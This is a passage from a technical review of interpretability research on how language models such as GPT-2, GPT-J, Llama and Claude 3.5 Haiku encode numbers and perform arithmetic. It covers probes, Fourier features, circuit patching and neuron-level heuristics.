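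They then tested whether the model used these positions between days when completing "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. When the prompt left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations mostly stayed close to one of the two days instead of falling between them, and moved towards the centre of the circle.

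Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle is better described as seven separate states in calendar order. They caution that weekdays are especially likely to fit this description because there are only seven of them. The finding removes one argument for computation over lookup, since seven separate points can serve as keys in a table just as well as angles to add.

### A spike is not a readable code

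Many studies detect periodic codes with a Fourier spectrum. To compute one, a researcher lists the values of each coordinate of the token vectors for 0 to 999, in order, applies Fourier analysis to each series, and sums the power at each period over all coordinates. A spike at period 10 means a pattern repeating every ten numbers is much stronger than patterns with nearby periods.

Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every text-trained system they tested. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, models with other architectures such as Mamba, and the much simpler word vectors of GloVe and FastText. The spikes also appeared when the team used no model and represented each number only by how often it occurs in the training text. Writers presumably favour round numbers, so the counts rise and fall with the last digit.

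These counts don't determine a number's last digit, because numbers with different last digits may have the same count. Fu and colleagues therefore also trained linear probes to read residues from the token vectors. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification. In a transformer with 300 million parameters, κ was 96 for period 2 and 85 for period 10. Probes trained on the raw counts had a κ near zero.

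A theorem in the same paper explains how a spike and a failed probe can go together. Sort the numbers into T classes by their residue, so that for T = 10 all numbers ending in 7 form one class. The between-class scatter measures how far the class averages lie from the overall average, and the within-class scatter measures how far the members of a class lie from their own average. Fu and colleagues prove that

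between-class scatter = Φ / N

where N is the number of tokens and Φ is the power at period T and its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on). If Φ is zero, all the class averages coincide, and a probe that separates classes by their averages has nothing to work with.

This makes periodic power necessary for the logistic regression probes the team used. The theorem covers every linear probe, which is slightly too strong. If half the even numbers lie at −1 and half at 1, and the odd numbers lie at 0, both groups have the same average, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies three-quarters of the numbers correctly.

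Periodic power is not sufficient, because it does not depend on the within-class scatter. The paper shows this with a code on a single line. For T = 5 and the numbers 0 to 24, one version is

e(n) = (n mod 5) + B·⌊n/5⌋

The first term is the residue, and ⌊n/5⌋ is the number of whole fives in n. Changing B moves the members of each class apart without changing the distances between the class averages.

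| B | Positions of 0 to 4 | Positions of 5 to 9 | Between-class scatter | Within-class scatter | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.1, 1.1, 2.1, 3.1, 4.1 | 2 | 0.02 | 100% |
| 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 2 | 50 | at most 36% |

Both codes have the same power, Φ = 50. With B = 0.1, each residue forms a tight cluster. With B = 5, the residues alternate along the line. A linear probe can divide a line into at most five stretches with one label each, so it gets at most 9 of the 25 numbers right. On longer ranges its accuracy drops towards the 20% expected from guessing.

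The second code is e(n) = n, an ordinary number line. It also has power at period 5, but no spike there, because neighbouring periods have similar power.

In a real model with many dimensions, a probe can choose its direction v. What matters is the largest value of

(vᵀS_B v) / (vᵀS_W v)

where S_B and S_W are matrices that record the two kinds of scatter in every direction. If magnitude varies along one direction and the residues along others, the probe can ignore magnitude and read the residues. If they share the same directions, the variation in magnitude can drown out the residues.

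### What makes residues readable

Fu and colleagues saw this failure in an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The LSTM was trained on the same text as the transformer and had more power at period 10, but the ratio above was about a hundred times smaller and its probes performed at chance. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised κ to 85 for period 2 and 39 for period 10. Two recent recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, came close to the transformer without such a change.

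The training text also mattered. The team kept the transformer fixed and removed different kinds of information from the text. The spikes remained after every change, but the probes for the last digit failed after at least one.

| Change to the training data | κ for period 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible at once | 77.2 |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers visible at once | 53.0 |
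| Only one number visible at once | 45.0 |
| Context limited to two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by sequences from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, with overall frequencies unchanged | about 0 |

Probes can therefore read a number's last digit from a transformer partly because the model learns from the words around the number and partly because it learns from other numbers nearby. Overall frequencies alone are enough to produce the spikes but contribute nothing to the probes' success.

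Well-known pretrained models do better than these small ones. In eight of them, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, κ was at least 98 for periods 2, 5 and 10. In some of the larger models, probes can also read remainders that no single decimal digit determines. For division by 3, κ was 34 in Llama 3.2 1B and 99.8 in Llama 3 8B, and for division by 7 it was 84 in DeepSeek-V3. The Llama 3 8B result is compatible with the failure of base 3 in Levy and Geva's test of the same model, because their score required all seven base-3 digits and the remainder is only the last of them.

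These results weaken any argument that relies on the spectrum alone. Štefánik and colleagues, for example, found that eight models shared the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number vectors. Patterns in the training text could explain much of that agreement, so the accuracy of their probes is better evidence that the models encode numbers in a similar way. Fu and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier work, including the study of modular addition by Nanda's team, but it applies less to that study because the team also removed the frequencies and measured how much worse the model performed.

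Even if a probe can read a number's residue, the model may not compute with it. Fu and colleagues trained two of their transformers further on long additions, and the one with readable residues learned faster than the one whose earlier training text had random numbers. However, the second model had also missed everything else that text teaches about numbers, so something other than the residues may explain why the first learned faster.

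### Digits and magnitude in the same vector

Levy and Geva present their digit code as an alternative to a code for value, and *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* likewise treats its probe's success as contradicting a linear code. The evidence for digits is strong, but it doesn't exclude a number line. In the base-2000 test, neighbouring numbers were only 0.18° apart on a single circle, so the test's failure shows that the code for value is imprecise. A logarithmic code for magnitude could exist and still fail this test.

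Levy and Geva plot numbers along the two main directions of variation in layer 2 of Llama 3 8B. The numbers form two half circles, one for 0 to 99 and one for the rest, and increase clockwise along each. Levy and Geva take this as a sign of circular digits, but a bent number line would look similar, and a half circle, unlike a full one, keeps its smallest and largest numbers apart. They also allow that the model may hold several representations of a number at once.

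A residual stream with thousands of dimensions has room for a separate circle for each period, as well as a direction for magnitude. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 on layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B and found that almost all of the probes' directions were perpendicular to one another. A layer can therefore read one circle without interference from the others.

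Using both codes together could also produce some of the errors that led Levy and Geva to look for digits. Suppose a model adds 132, 238, 324 and 139, and its circles correctly give a last digit of 3. If its number line puts the sum near 826, the closest number ending in 3 is 823, which is 10 below the correct answer of 833. An answer of 633, which Levy and Geva also give as a typical error, is too far off for this explanation and looks more like a mistake in the hundreds digit.

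## Evidence from interventions on layers and directions

A model may not use every code that probes can read from it. To find out which codes it uses, researchers have intervened on whole feedforward layers, the periodic parts of layer outputs, and fitted codes for single numbers.

### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 blocks, sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit ending above 32 is a valid continuation. They scored the model by its probability difference:

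Σ p(y) over endings y > YY − Σ p(y) over endings y ≤ YY

Here YY is the last two digits of the starting year and p(y) is the probability of the ending y. The score is 1 if all the probability falls on valid endings and −1 if it all falls on invalid ones. Over 10,000 sentences with 120 different nouns, GPT-2 averaged 0.817, and its most likely ending was always valid.

The study used path patching to find the components responsible. Path patching changes only what one component sends along a chosen route, for example from feedforward layer 10 straight to the output scores, whereas ordinary activation patching affects everything downstream of the replaced activation. The replacement activations came from the same sentences with a starting year ending in 01. The endings 02 to 32 are valid after "1701" but not after "1732", so patching a layer that matters lowers the probability difference.

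The team tested all 144 attention heads and all 12 feedforward layers. Feedforward layers 8 to 11 (the last four, counting from 0) and one attention head contributed most to the output scores. Seven heads in layers 5 to 9 brought the starting year to the end of the sentence. When only this circuit received the real starting year and the rest of the model received 01, the model kept 89.5% of its performance. When the inputs were swapped, this figure fell to −36.6%, meaning invalid endings had become more likely than valid ones.

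The team converted each layer's output into scores for the possible endings and arranged them in a grid, with a row for each starting year and a column for each ending. A greater-than rule fills the upper triangle of this grid, because in row 32 it raises every column after 32. The outputs of layers 9 and 10 have this shape. Layer 11 raises roughly the first 50 years after the start, which sets a maximum length for the war. Layer 8 shows only a diagonal. It works mainly through the later layers, since patching its direct contribution cut performance by 14%, while patching its contribution through those layers cut it by 39%. For layer 10, patching the direct contribution cut performance by 56%, and patching the indirect contribution cut it by 16%.

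Both designs for this task, a hundred thresholds and a hundred table entries, would produce a triangle, and the patching doesn't distinguish between them either. Given the year 1701, a table returns its entry for 01 and a set of thresholds responds to the value 1, and both then favour every ending from 02 upwards.

In the inputs to the four layers, the two main directions of variation arrange the starting years in order along a curve. Removing those directions made little difference to the model's comparison of years, although it should have ruined the comparison if the layers relied on position along the curve. Removing all linearly readable information about the year from the attention heads' output lowered the score only from 81.7% to 64.7%. These results count against the idea that the layers apply thresholds along a single number line, although the year may have reached the layers in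 a form that the removal missed.

Hanna and colleagues then tried the circuit on other prompts. It accounted for most of GPT-2's performance on "The price of that [luxury good] ranges from $17YY to $17". GPT-2 also used the circuit on "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", where it wrongly favoured later years. On "17YY is smaller than 17", which the circuit could have solved, GPT-2 used other components and repeated YY.

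Hanna et al. conclude that the mechanism is somewhere between memorization and generalization. The circuit could be a lookup table, in which the heads deliver the year and the feedforward layers make the endings memorized for that year more likely. They support this possibility with the lack of causal evidence for the ordered curve and the model's failure at less-than. The second reason seems weak, since a layer with a built-in greater-than rule would also fail at less-than. They don't call the mechanism plain memorization because GPT-2 recognises, imperfectly, when a comparison is needed and which number to compare with, across quite different sentences.

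Later work has made it less certain which connections belong to the circuit. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested whether six published circuits perform as well as the full model, whether removing each circuit removes all information relevant to the task, and whether every connection in it is necessary. The greater-than circuit failed all three of these strict tests. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treated each position in the sentence separately and found circuits for the same task that were about as faithful to the model with orders of magnitude fewer connections. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that GPT-2 small uses different connections when the same task is worded differently. This seems to conflict with the original circuit's success on new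 prompts, perhaps because Hanna's team counted whole layers, whereas the newer work compares individual connections. These three results do not affect the finding that layers 9 and 10 have triangular outputs.

### The same task through a transcoder

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, repeats the analysis with learned features in place of neurons. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse substitute for the feedforward layers in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. The transcoder has 589,824 features, sixteen times the number of feedforward neurons in GPT-2 small. Goodfire selected the features with the most influence on the prediction for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then recorded which endings each feature promotes for about 100 starting years.

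Some of the most influential features hardly depend on the starting year. One always promotes endings above 60, including 62 for a war that began in 1790. Others respond to very few starting years. One is active only for years ending in 06 to 14, where it promotes endings from about 10 to 30 and suppresses higher ones, and another is active only for years ending in 11. Goodfire remarks that such features look more like special-case lookups than the neurons that Hanna's team described.

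Other features have no obvious role in the task. One promotes even endings after odd starting years, and in ordinary text it responds most strongly just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons". Another promotes multiples of five.

The narrow features are weaker evidence for a table than they appear. The team selected features on a single prompt, so it was bound to find some that respond near 11 and could not tell whether they belong to an evenly spaced series. Sparse training also favours features that are rarely active, so it can split a continuous quantity into short ranges, as it did with the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The heatmaps are sometimes inconsistent with the text examples. For instance, the feature that seems specific to 11 responds to many other numbers in ordinary text. Most importantly, the team measured what each feature would contribute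 to the output scores but did not switch any feature off, so the result is more a description of the substitute than a test of the model.

### Removing waves from the layers' outputs

Researchers can also remove part of a layer's output and leave the rest. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. It reached 99.74% accuracy on held-out sums. The dataset has about one example for each unordered pair of numbers, so the reversed form of a test sum was probably missing from the training examples too. The model is therefore unlikely to have relied on a memorized table of whole sums, though it could still have used a table of digit pairs.

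The scores for the possible answers from 0 to 520 can be written as a sum of waves, where wave number k has a period of 520/k. Low-frequency waves, those with k below 50, have periods longer than about 10, so they can indicate only the rough size of the answer. High-frequency waves, with periods including 10, 5, 2.5 and 2, can indicate its last digit. Keeping only the wave of period 2 still let the model get odd and even right 99.59% of the time. Keeping only the wave of period 520 made nearly all answers wrong, but they clustered around the correct one.

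To remove a set of waves, the team replaced the output x of an attention or feedforward layer with the closest vector y that satisfies

B F W y = 0

W converts the vector into scores for the number tokens, F splits those scores into waves, and B selects the waves to remove. The filter therefore makes the smallest change that stops the layer from adding those waves directly to the scores. The table gives the model's accuracy with the filter applied to every layer of the named type.

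| Layers filtered | Low frequencies removed | High frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| Feedforward only | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

When Zhou and colleagues removed low frequencies from the feedforward outputs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but kept the correct last digit. When they removed high frequencies from the attention outputs, the answers were off by less than 6. They infer that feedforward layers mainly estimate the size of the sum and attention layers mainly determine its last digit.

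The regular errors are good evidence that the model does not store a separate entry for each pair of numbers, but the same errors would occur if it combined a small table for last digits with a rough estimate of size.

The evidence that feedforward layers handle size while attention handles last digits is weaker. If the two kinds of layer handled last digits independently, removing the high frequencies from both should have reduced accuracy to about 77%. It fell to 27%, so the feedforward layers also supply information about last digits, and attention can largely make up for its absence. The low frequencies show the same pattern with the roles reversed, with attention supplying some information about size.

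The filter also detects only what a layer adds directly to the answer scores. A feedforward layer could compute the last digit and write it in directions that don't affect those scores, and a later attention head could then copy it into directions that do. Using the filter, we would wrongly attribute the digit to the head. GPT-J has heads that could do this copying. Kantamneni and Tegmark found five, mostly in layers 24 to 26, that attend to the last token, take their input from earlier feedforward layers and write the sum to the output. Nobody has shown that GPT-2-XL has such heads, but the filter experiment can't rule them out.

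Zhou and colleagues also changed the vectors that training starts with. GPT-2 small, trained on the sums from random weights, reached 53.95% accuracy. With fixed number vectors from the pretrained model, it reached 100% from each of five random starting points. GPT-2-XL trained from random weights reached 94.44%, but it developed no periodic structure, and its wrong answers were off by at most 2. These results suggest that the layers need periodic input to get last digits exactly right, though the pretrained vectors may also have helped in other ways.

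### Patching a fitted helix

The filters remove waves from layer outputs without testing how the model codes the two numbers it adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their generalized helix as a formula for that code. For a number a, it gives the residual-stream vector

h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

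The matrix C assigns each of the nine values in B(a) a direction in the residual stream. C was found by reducing the vectors for 0 to 99 to their 100 main directions of variation and fitting a linear regression.

The test replaced the vector at the first number in a prompt such as "38+48=" with the formula's vector for 27. If the formula captures what the model uses, the score for 75 (27+48) should rise as much as it does with the real vector for 27. The comparison fits were the circles without the line, the nine main directions of variation (PCA) and a polynomial with nine terms. The table gives the average rise in the correct answer's score in GPT-J, at the best layer for each method.

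| Task | Real vector | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, solve for x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

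For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the real vector's effect, and most of that comes from its circular components. The helix does worse than PCA at division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving for x, so the real vectors must contain something it leaves out.

Two controls make the addition result more convincing. The helix fit still beat PCA when the team left the patched numbers out of the regression, and it had no causal effect when they shuffled the numbers before fitting. Removing the helix directions from the residual stream also damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector. That is a much stronger result than Hanna's team got from removing the ordered curve in GPT-2 small, and it is the best evidence here that a model depends on the representation researchers found.

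At the "=" position, the same formula describes the sum. In some layers of GPT-J, a helix for a + b with nine parameters worked better in patching than the 27 main directions of variation. Eleven of the 28 feedforward layers were enough for 95% of the total effect, and they fall into two groups. The outputs of layers 14 to 18 look more and more like the helix for a + b, and they affect the answer mostly through later layers. Layers from 19 on write more directly to the output scores. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the earlier group builds the helix for the sum and the later group reads the answer from it.

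When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. A failure to carry would also produce answers that are 10 too low, but these errors were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. Reading the answer from circles explains the errors better, because the numbers 10 above and 10 below the answer are the easiest to confuse with it on those circles.

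Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that adds the angles, so it is still unclear how layers 14 to 18 turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b. They point out that even one-layer networks can do this in more than one way, including the pizza algorithm. The helix for a + b also had less causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. This is a little surprising, since Llama's gated layers can multiply directly and GPT-J's plain ones can't. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the gated layers make other methods available. Feucht and colleagues have since found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that write to circles of particular periods, which partly explains how that model does the addition.

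Until someone isolates this step, the helix is evidence only about the computation's input and output. A lookup table of last digits could also turn two circles into a third, as long as the vectors it outputs for the ten digits lie on a circle.

### What a patched direction can and cannot show

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that patching a direction can also mislead by activating a dormant pathway. Suppose the activation has two coordinates. The first differs between prompts but has no effect on later layers. The second would affect later layers, but it is always zero. Prompt A has the activation (1, 0) and prompt B has (−1, 0). Patching B's value into A along the diagonal direction between the two coordinates gives (0, −1). The second coordinate is now nonzero, so the answer changes, although neither coordinate carries the difference between A and B to the output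 when the model runs normally.

A large effect is no safeguard. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examined methods that train a direction to change the answer when patched. In a movie-review task, such a direction moved the answer of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B three times as far as patching the entire activation. They prove that, to a first approximation,

effect of the whole = effect of the part + effect of the rest

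If patching the direction alone has an effect of 3 and patching the whole activation has an effect of 1, the rest of the activation must have an effect of −2. The direction has such a large effect because patching it alone leaves out the part of the activation that has the opposite effect, so it does not necessarily isolate the concept any better. Changing only the training goal, from producing the largest possible effect to matching the effect of the full input, removed most of the excess.

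The helix is less vulnerable to both problems because Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to the activations rather than the answers. Removing it also makes the model worse at addition, which would not happen if the patch worked only through a dormant route. However, they chose which periods to combine based on the effect on the answer, and on the modulo 2 task the helix had a slightly larger effect than the real vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz's argument implies that this small difference is not evidence that the formula describes the number better than the model's own activation does.

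None of these experiments changes the weights. Replacing the vector for 38 with the vector for 27 gives the feedforward layers an input they already receive whenever the prompt contains 27, so a table and a rule that agree on ordinary sums will also agree on the patched ones. To distinguish them, a patch has to create an input that no real number produces. For example, it could keep the line and the long circle of 27 but take the short circles from 24. In the prompt "27+48=", a layer that adds circle by circle should then produce 72, the number nearest to 75 that ends in 2, whereas a table of whole numbers has no entry for such an input. Levy and Geva did something similar when they reversed the directions for one digit, but the model seldom gave exactly the intended number. Even if a model did give 72, that would not rule out a table of last digits, which would produce the same result.

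### Values that a model represents but does not pass on

Carrying is an intermediate step in long addition, and probes can decode carries from a model's activations. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tried to control these carries by patching activations between paired sums that differ in whether a particular column receives a carry. Across 64 pairs, patching never produced the complete answer expected from the changed carry. Directions trained to control the carry did not do so reliably either. The paper cautions that these failures may only reflect patching in the wrong places, poorly trained directions, or a wrong assumption that the model uses carries at all.

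A failed patch is easier to interpret when a similar patch succeeds in the same place. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, had this advantage. They trained small transformers with 10 layers to find one digit of a number in another base. The prompt gives a number N below 1,000, a base B from 2 to 30 and a digit position D, and the answer is

⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

For N = 427, B = 5 and D = 2, the first step is 5² = 25. Then 427/25 = 17.08, which rounds down to 17, and 17 mod 5 = 2. Across three training runs, the models got 99.83% of answers right on combinations of numbers and bases missing from the training data, so they had not memorized those combinations.

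Linear probes decoded every step of the formula. At the token for D, they decoded Bᴰ perfectly and the rounded quotient with an R² of 0.96. They decoded the final answer in late layers at the output position. This suggests that the model calculates the quotient at D's position and sends it to the output.

If the output used the quotient at D's position, changing N should change what the output receives from that position. Darade and Thorat tested this by replacing everything that attention carries from D's position to the output with the values from another prompt. When the other prompt had a different N or a different B, the model still gave its original answer every time. When it had a different D, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time, which shows that the route works and that the method can detect what it carries. The route carries the digit position but not the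 quotient, which is readable at D's position but which the output doesn't use through this route.

Part of the explanation is that probes could already recover much of the quotient from networks with random weights, and training closed at most a third of the remaining gap. Darade and Thorat also suggest that, because a feedforward layer applies the same weights at every position, weights that help combine N, B and D at the output may produce similar quantities at other positions, where nothing depends on them.

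A search for the smallest set of attention routes that keeps most of the performance also showed that N, B and D travel mostly separately to the output position, where the model combines them. The study does not examine how the model combines them, so it may still calculate the quotient there, by the textbook formula or some other rule.

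## Evidence from single neurons and learned features

The helix experiments identify what goes into GPT-J's feedforward layers and what comes out, but not how the layers turn one into the other. To find out, researchers have broken the layers down into either the model's own neurons or learned features used in place of those neurons.

Nikankin and colleagues, who traced the route of a sum through Llama 3 8B, also studied the neurons along it. They repeated the analysis in Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They did not train any of the models further on arithmetic. The prompts use numbers from 0 to 300 and leave out problems whose answer is negative or takes more than one token. Division ignores the remainder, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. The table shows how often each model answers correctly.

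| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The two older models do well at division mainly because half of the division problems have the answer 0. The team searched for important neurons using only prompts that the model answered correctly. Pythia-6.9B answered one subtraction prompt in 25 correctly, so the neurons found for subtraction may reveal little about how the model usually subtracts.

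### Two hundred neurons per layer

To measure a neuron's importance, the team patched its activation at the "=" position, for example from "21+17=" into "226−68=". The effect of the replacement is

½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

where r is the original answer (158), r′ is the other prompt's answer (38), and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the replacement. If the replacement doubles the probability of 38 and halves that of 158, the effect is 1.

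Few neurons had a large effect. The team kept the 200 most important of the 14,336 neurons in each layer of the second half of Llama 3 8B and set the others to their average values. The remaining circuit was highly "faithful" to the full model. Faithfulness is based on the right answer's score divided by the highest score of any token, rescaled so that the full model gets 1 and a model with every component averaged gets 0. This measure is lenient. If the right answer scored 19 and a wrong one 20, the model would answer incorrectly, but the ratio would still be 0.95.

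Each operation has a set of 200 neurons per layer. For any two operations, the shared neurons make up on average 54% of the two sets combined. Nikankin and colleagues treat this overlap as low, but it means that in a typical layer about 140 of each operation's 200 neurons serve both operations. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about three.

### Matching neurons to heuristics

The team then plotted each important neuron's activation on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. Many grids showed stripes, blocks or diagonal bands, which the team sorted by eye into five types of heuristic.

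| Type | When the neuron fires | Example from Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | One of the numbers, or the answer, lies in an interval | Subtractions with answers from 150 to 180 (layer 24) |
| Residue | One of the numbers, or the answer, leaves a certain remainder | Sums in which a number leaves 2 after division by 5 (layer 17) |
| Digit pattern | One of the numbers, or the answer, has certain digits in certain places | Sums with 6 as the tens digit (layer 31) |
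| Equal numbers | Both numbers are the same | Subtractions such as 68 − 68, where the neuron promotes "0" (layer 30) |
| Several results | The answer is one of two to four unrelated values (division only) | Answers such as 4, 5 and 7 |

An automatic procedure matched neurons to these types. For example, one heuristic for subtraction is "the answer lies between 150 and 180", which is true of 4,216 problems with numbers from 0 to 300. The procedure takes the 4,216 problems on which a neuron is most active and matches the neuron to the heuristic if at least 60% of them have an answer in that range.

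For a heuristic that should promote answers directly, the procedure first multiplies the neuron's activation on each problem by the score its writing vector gives the right answer. A neuron therefore has to fire on the right problems and also promote their answers. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often don't promote answers but seem to write information that later layers use, so the procedure considers only their activation.

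By this procedure, 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation matched at least one heuristic, and a neuron could match several. The team chose the 60% threshold after estimating by hand how many wrong and missed matches different thresholds produced. For some broad heuristics, 60% is only slightly above chance. Half of all numbers are even, so a neuron whose activation is unrelated to parity would already reach about 50% for "the first number is even". The 91% would be easier to interpret alongside the share of unimportant neurons that match at least one heuristic.

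In 226 − 68 = 158, the layer 24 neuron fires because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. If a second neuron promoted answers ending in 8 and a third promoted answers with 5 as the tens digit, 158 would be the only number promoted by all three. Numbers such as 168, 155 and 258 would each be promoted by two. No single neuron has to identify the answer or be reliable, as long as enough of them promote the right number.

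### Switching heuristics off

Nikankin and colleagues tested the heuristics with two ablation experiments. In one, they set all of a heuristic's neurons to zero and tested the model on 100 problems that meet the heuristic's condition and 100 that don't, all of which it had answered correctly before. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on problems that met the condition, and usually fell less on the others.

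A table with one entry per problem would not produce this result, because the damage extends across problems that share a property. The team gives two reasons why most answers stayed correct. Some neurons fail to fire on many of the problems that meet their condition, and each problem relies on several heuristics, so the rest can make up for the loss of one. Knowing what the wrong answers were would be useful. If removing the neurons for a last digit left answers of about the right size but with a wrong last digit, that would support the team's interpretation much more directly than a drop in accuracy does.

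In the other experiment, the team identified which heuristics apply to each problem and switched off the neurons that best matched those heuristics. In all four models, this reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that don't apply.

This experiment confirms that the labels are predictive, since the team could use them to pick out the neurons that matter for a problem without running the model on it. But it can't show how those neurons work together. Neurons from heuristics that don't apply to a problem are mostly inactive on it, so setting them to zero changes little. Any mechanism built from selective neurons would produce the same result, including one that follows a general rule.

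### Wrong answers and earlier checkpoints

In a comparison of 50 problems that Llama 3 8B answered correctly and 50 that it got wrong, more heuristic neurons applied, on average, to the problems it got wrong. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the model answered correctly when enough heuristics applied and made mistakes when too few did.

Together, these neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less on the failed problems. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model fails because its heuristics promote the right answer too weakly, not because it lacks heuristics. But the difference was small, and they measured only the neurons' effect on the right answer. A model chooses the token with the highest score, so a strongly promoted right answer still loses if a wrong one scores higher. Extra neurons may well raise the scores of wrong answers too. In the small networks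 trained on modular addition, answers were exact because errors from different neurons cancelled. If Llama's neurons work similarly, how well their effects balance matters more than how many of them contribute.

The team also tracked the heuristics through training by comparing 13 published checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000 to the last step, 143,000. The heuristic neurons found in the final model appeared gradually. At each checkpoint, those already present accounted for an average of 79% of the total contribution of that checkpoint's heuristic neurons. Switching off 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint.

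The team found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism. By contrast, the network that Nanda and colleagues studied first memorized its training pairs and then discarded the memorized answers. But the team started its comparison at step 23,000, 16% of the way through training, because earlier checkpoints were poor at arithmetic. The comparison would therefore miss an early phase in which the model had memorized only a few common sums.

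### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Researchers found the same kind of heuristics in a larger commercial model by studying learned features instead of neurons. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to imitate the feedforward layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a given prompt, they traced which active features influence which others, and grouped features with similar roles.

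On the path that estimates the size of 36 + 59, features for adding a number near 57 feed into a feature for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60", which feeds into one for sums near 92. On the path for the last digit, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" feeds into one for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (Asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the 1, which is a different method.)

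The traced paths describe the transcoder, so Anthropic's researchers tested them by intervening on Claude itself. They reversed the sign of a group of features and observed the effect on later features and on the answer. Reversing the features for the final 6 disrupted the whole last-digit path but left most of the size path intact, and the model answered 98, which has the last digit expected from 9 + 9. But reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, where 6 + 6 would give 92, so the researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. When they reversed the features for "6 plus 9", the model's predictions spread over about five neighbouring numbers. Reversing the approximate features for the two inputs disrupted the size path but did not change the last digit.

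These errors follow a pattern, which rules out a separate entry for 36 + 59. They also fit the separation of size and last digit that Zhou and colleagues found by filtering waves out of GPT-2-XL. However, reversing a feature goes further than switching it off, because it gives the later layers an input that ordinary text may never produce.

The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in text with no explicit addition problem. In a table where costs rise by about 9,000 a month, the entry after 26,880 is 35,820, so the thousands go from 26 to 35. In a list of references, the feature is active before the year in "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995". *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Lindsey and colleagues found that five features from the circuit for plain sums are active in this citation. They combine with features for journals founded around 1960 and for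 journals founded in a year ending in 0.

To test whether Claude uses the addition feature when it predicts 1995 as the year of volume 36 of *Polymer*, the team replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9". The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the last digit of the year comes from the table entry. This is better evidence than the feature's activity alone, and it makes it unlikely that Claude had simply memorized the year for this volume.

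A table entry for a sum can also serve as an intermediate step in a longer calculation. For example, Claude answers 27 when given "(4 + 5) \* 3". The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. When other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the features for 4 + 5 also activate features that use the 9 to reach 27.

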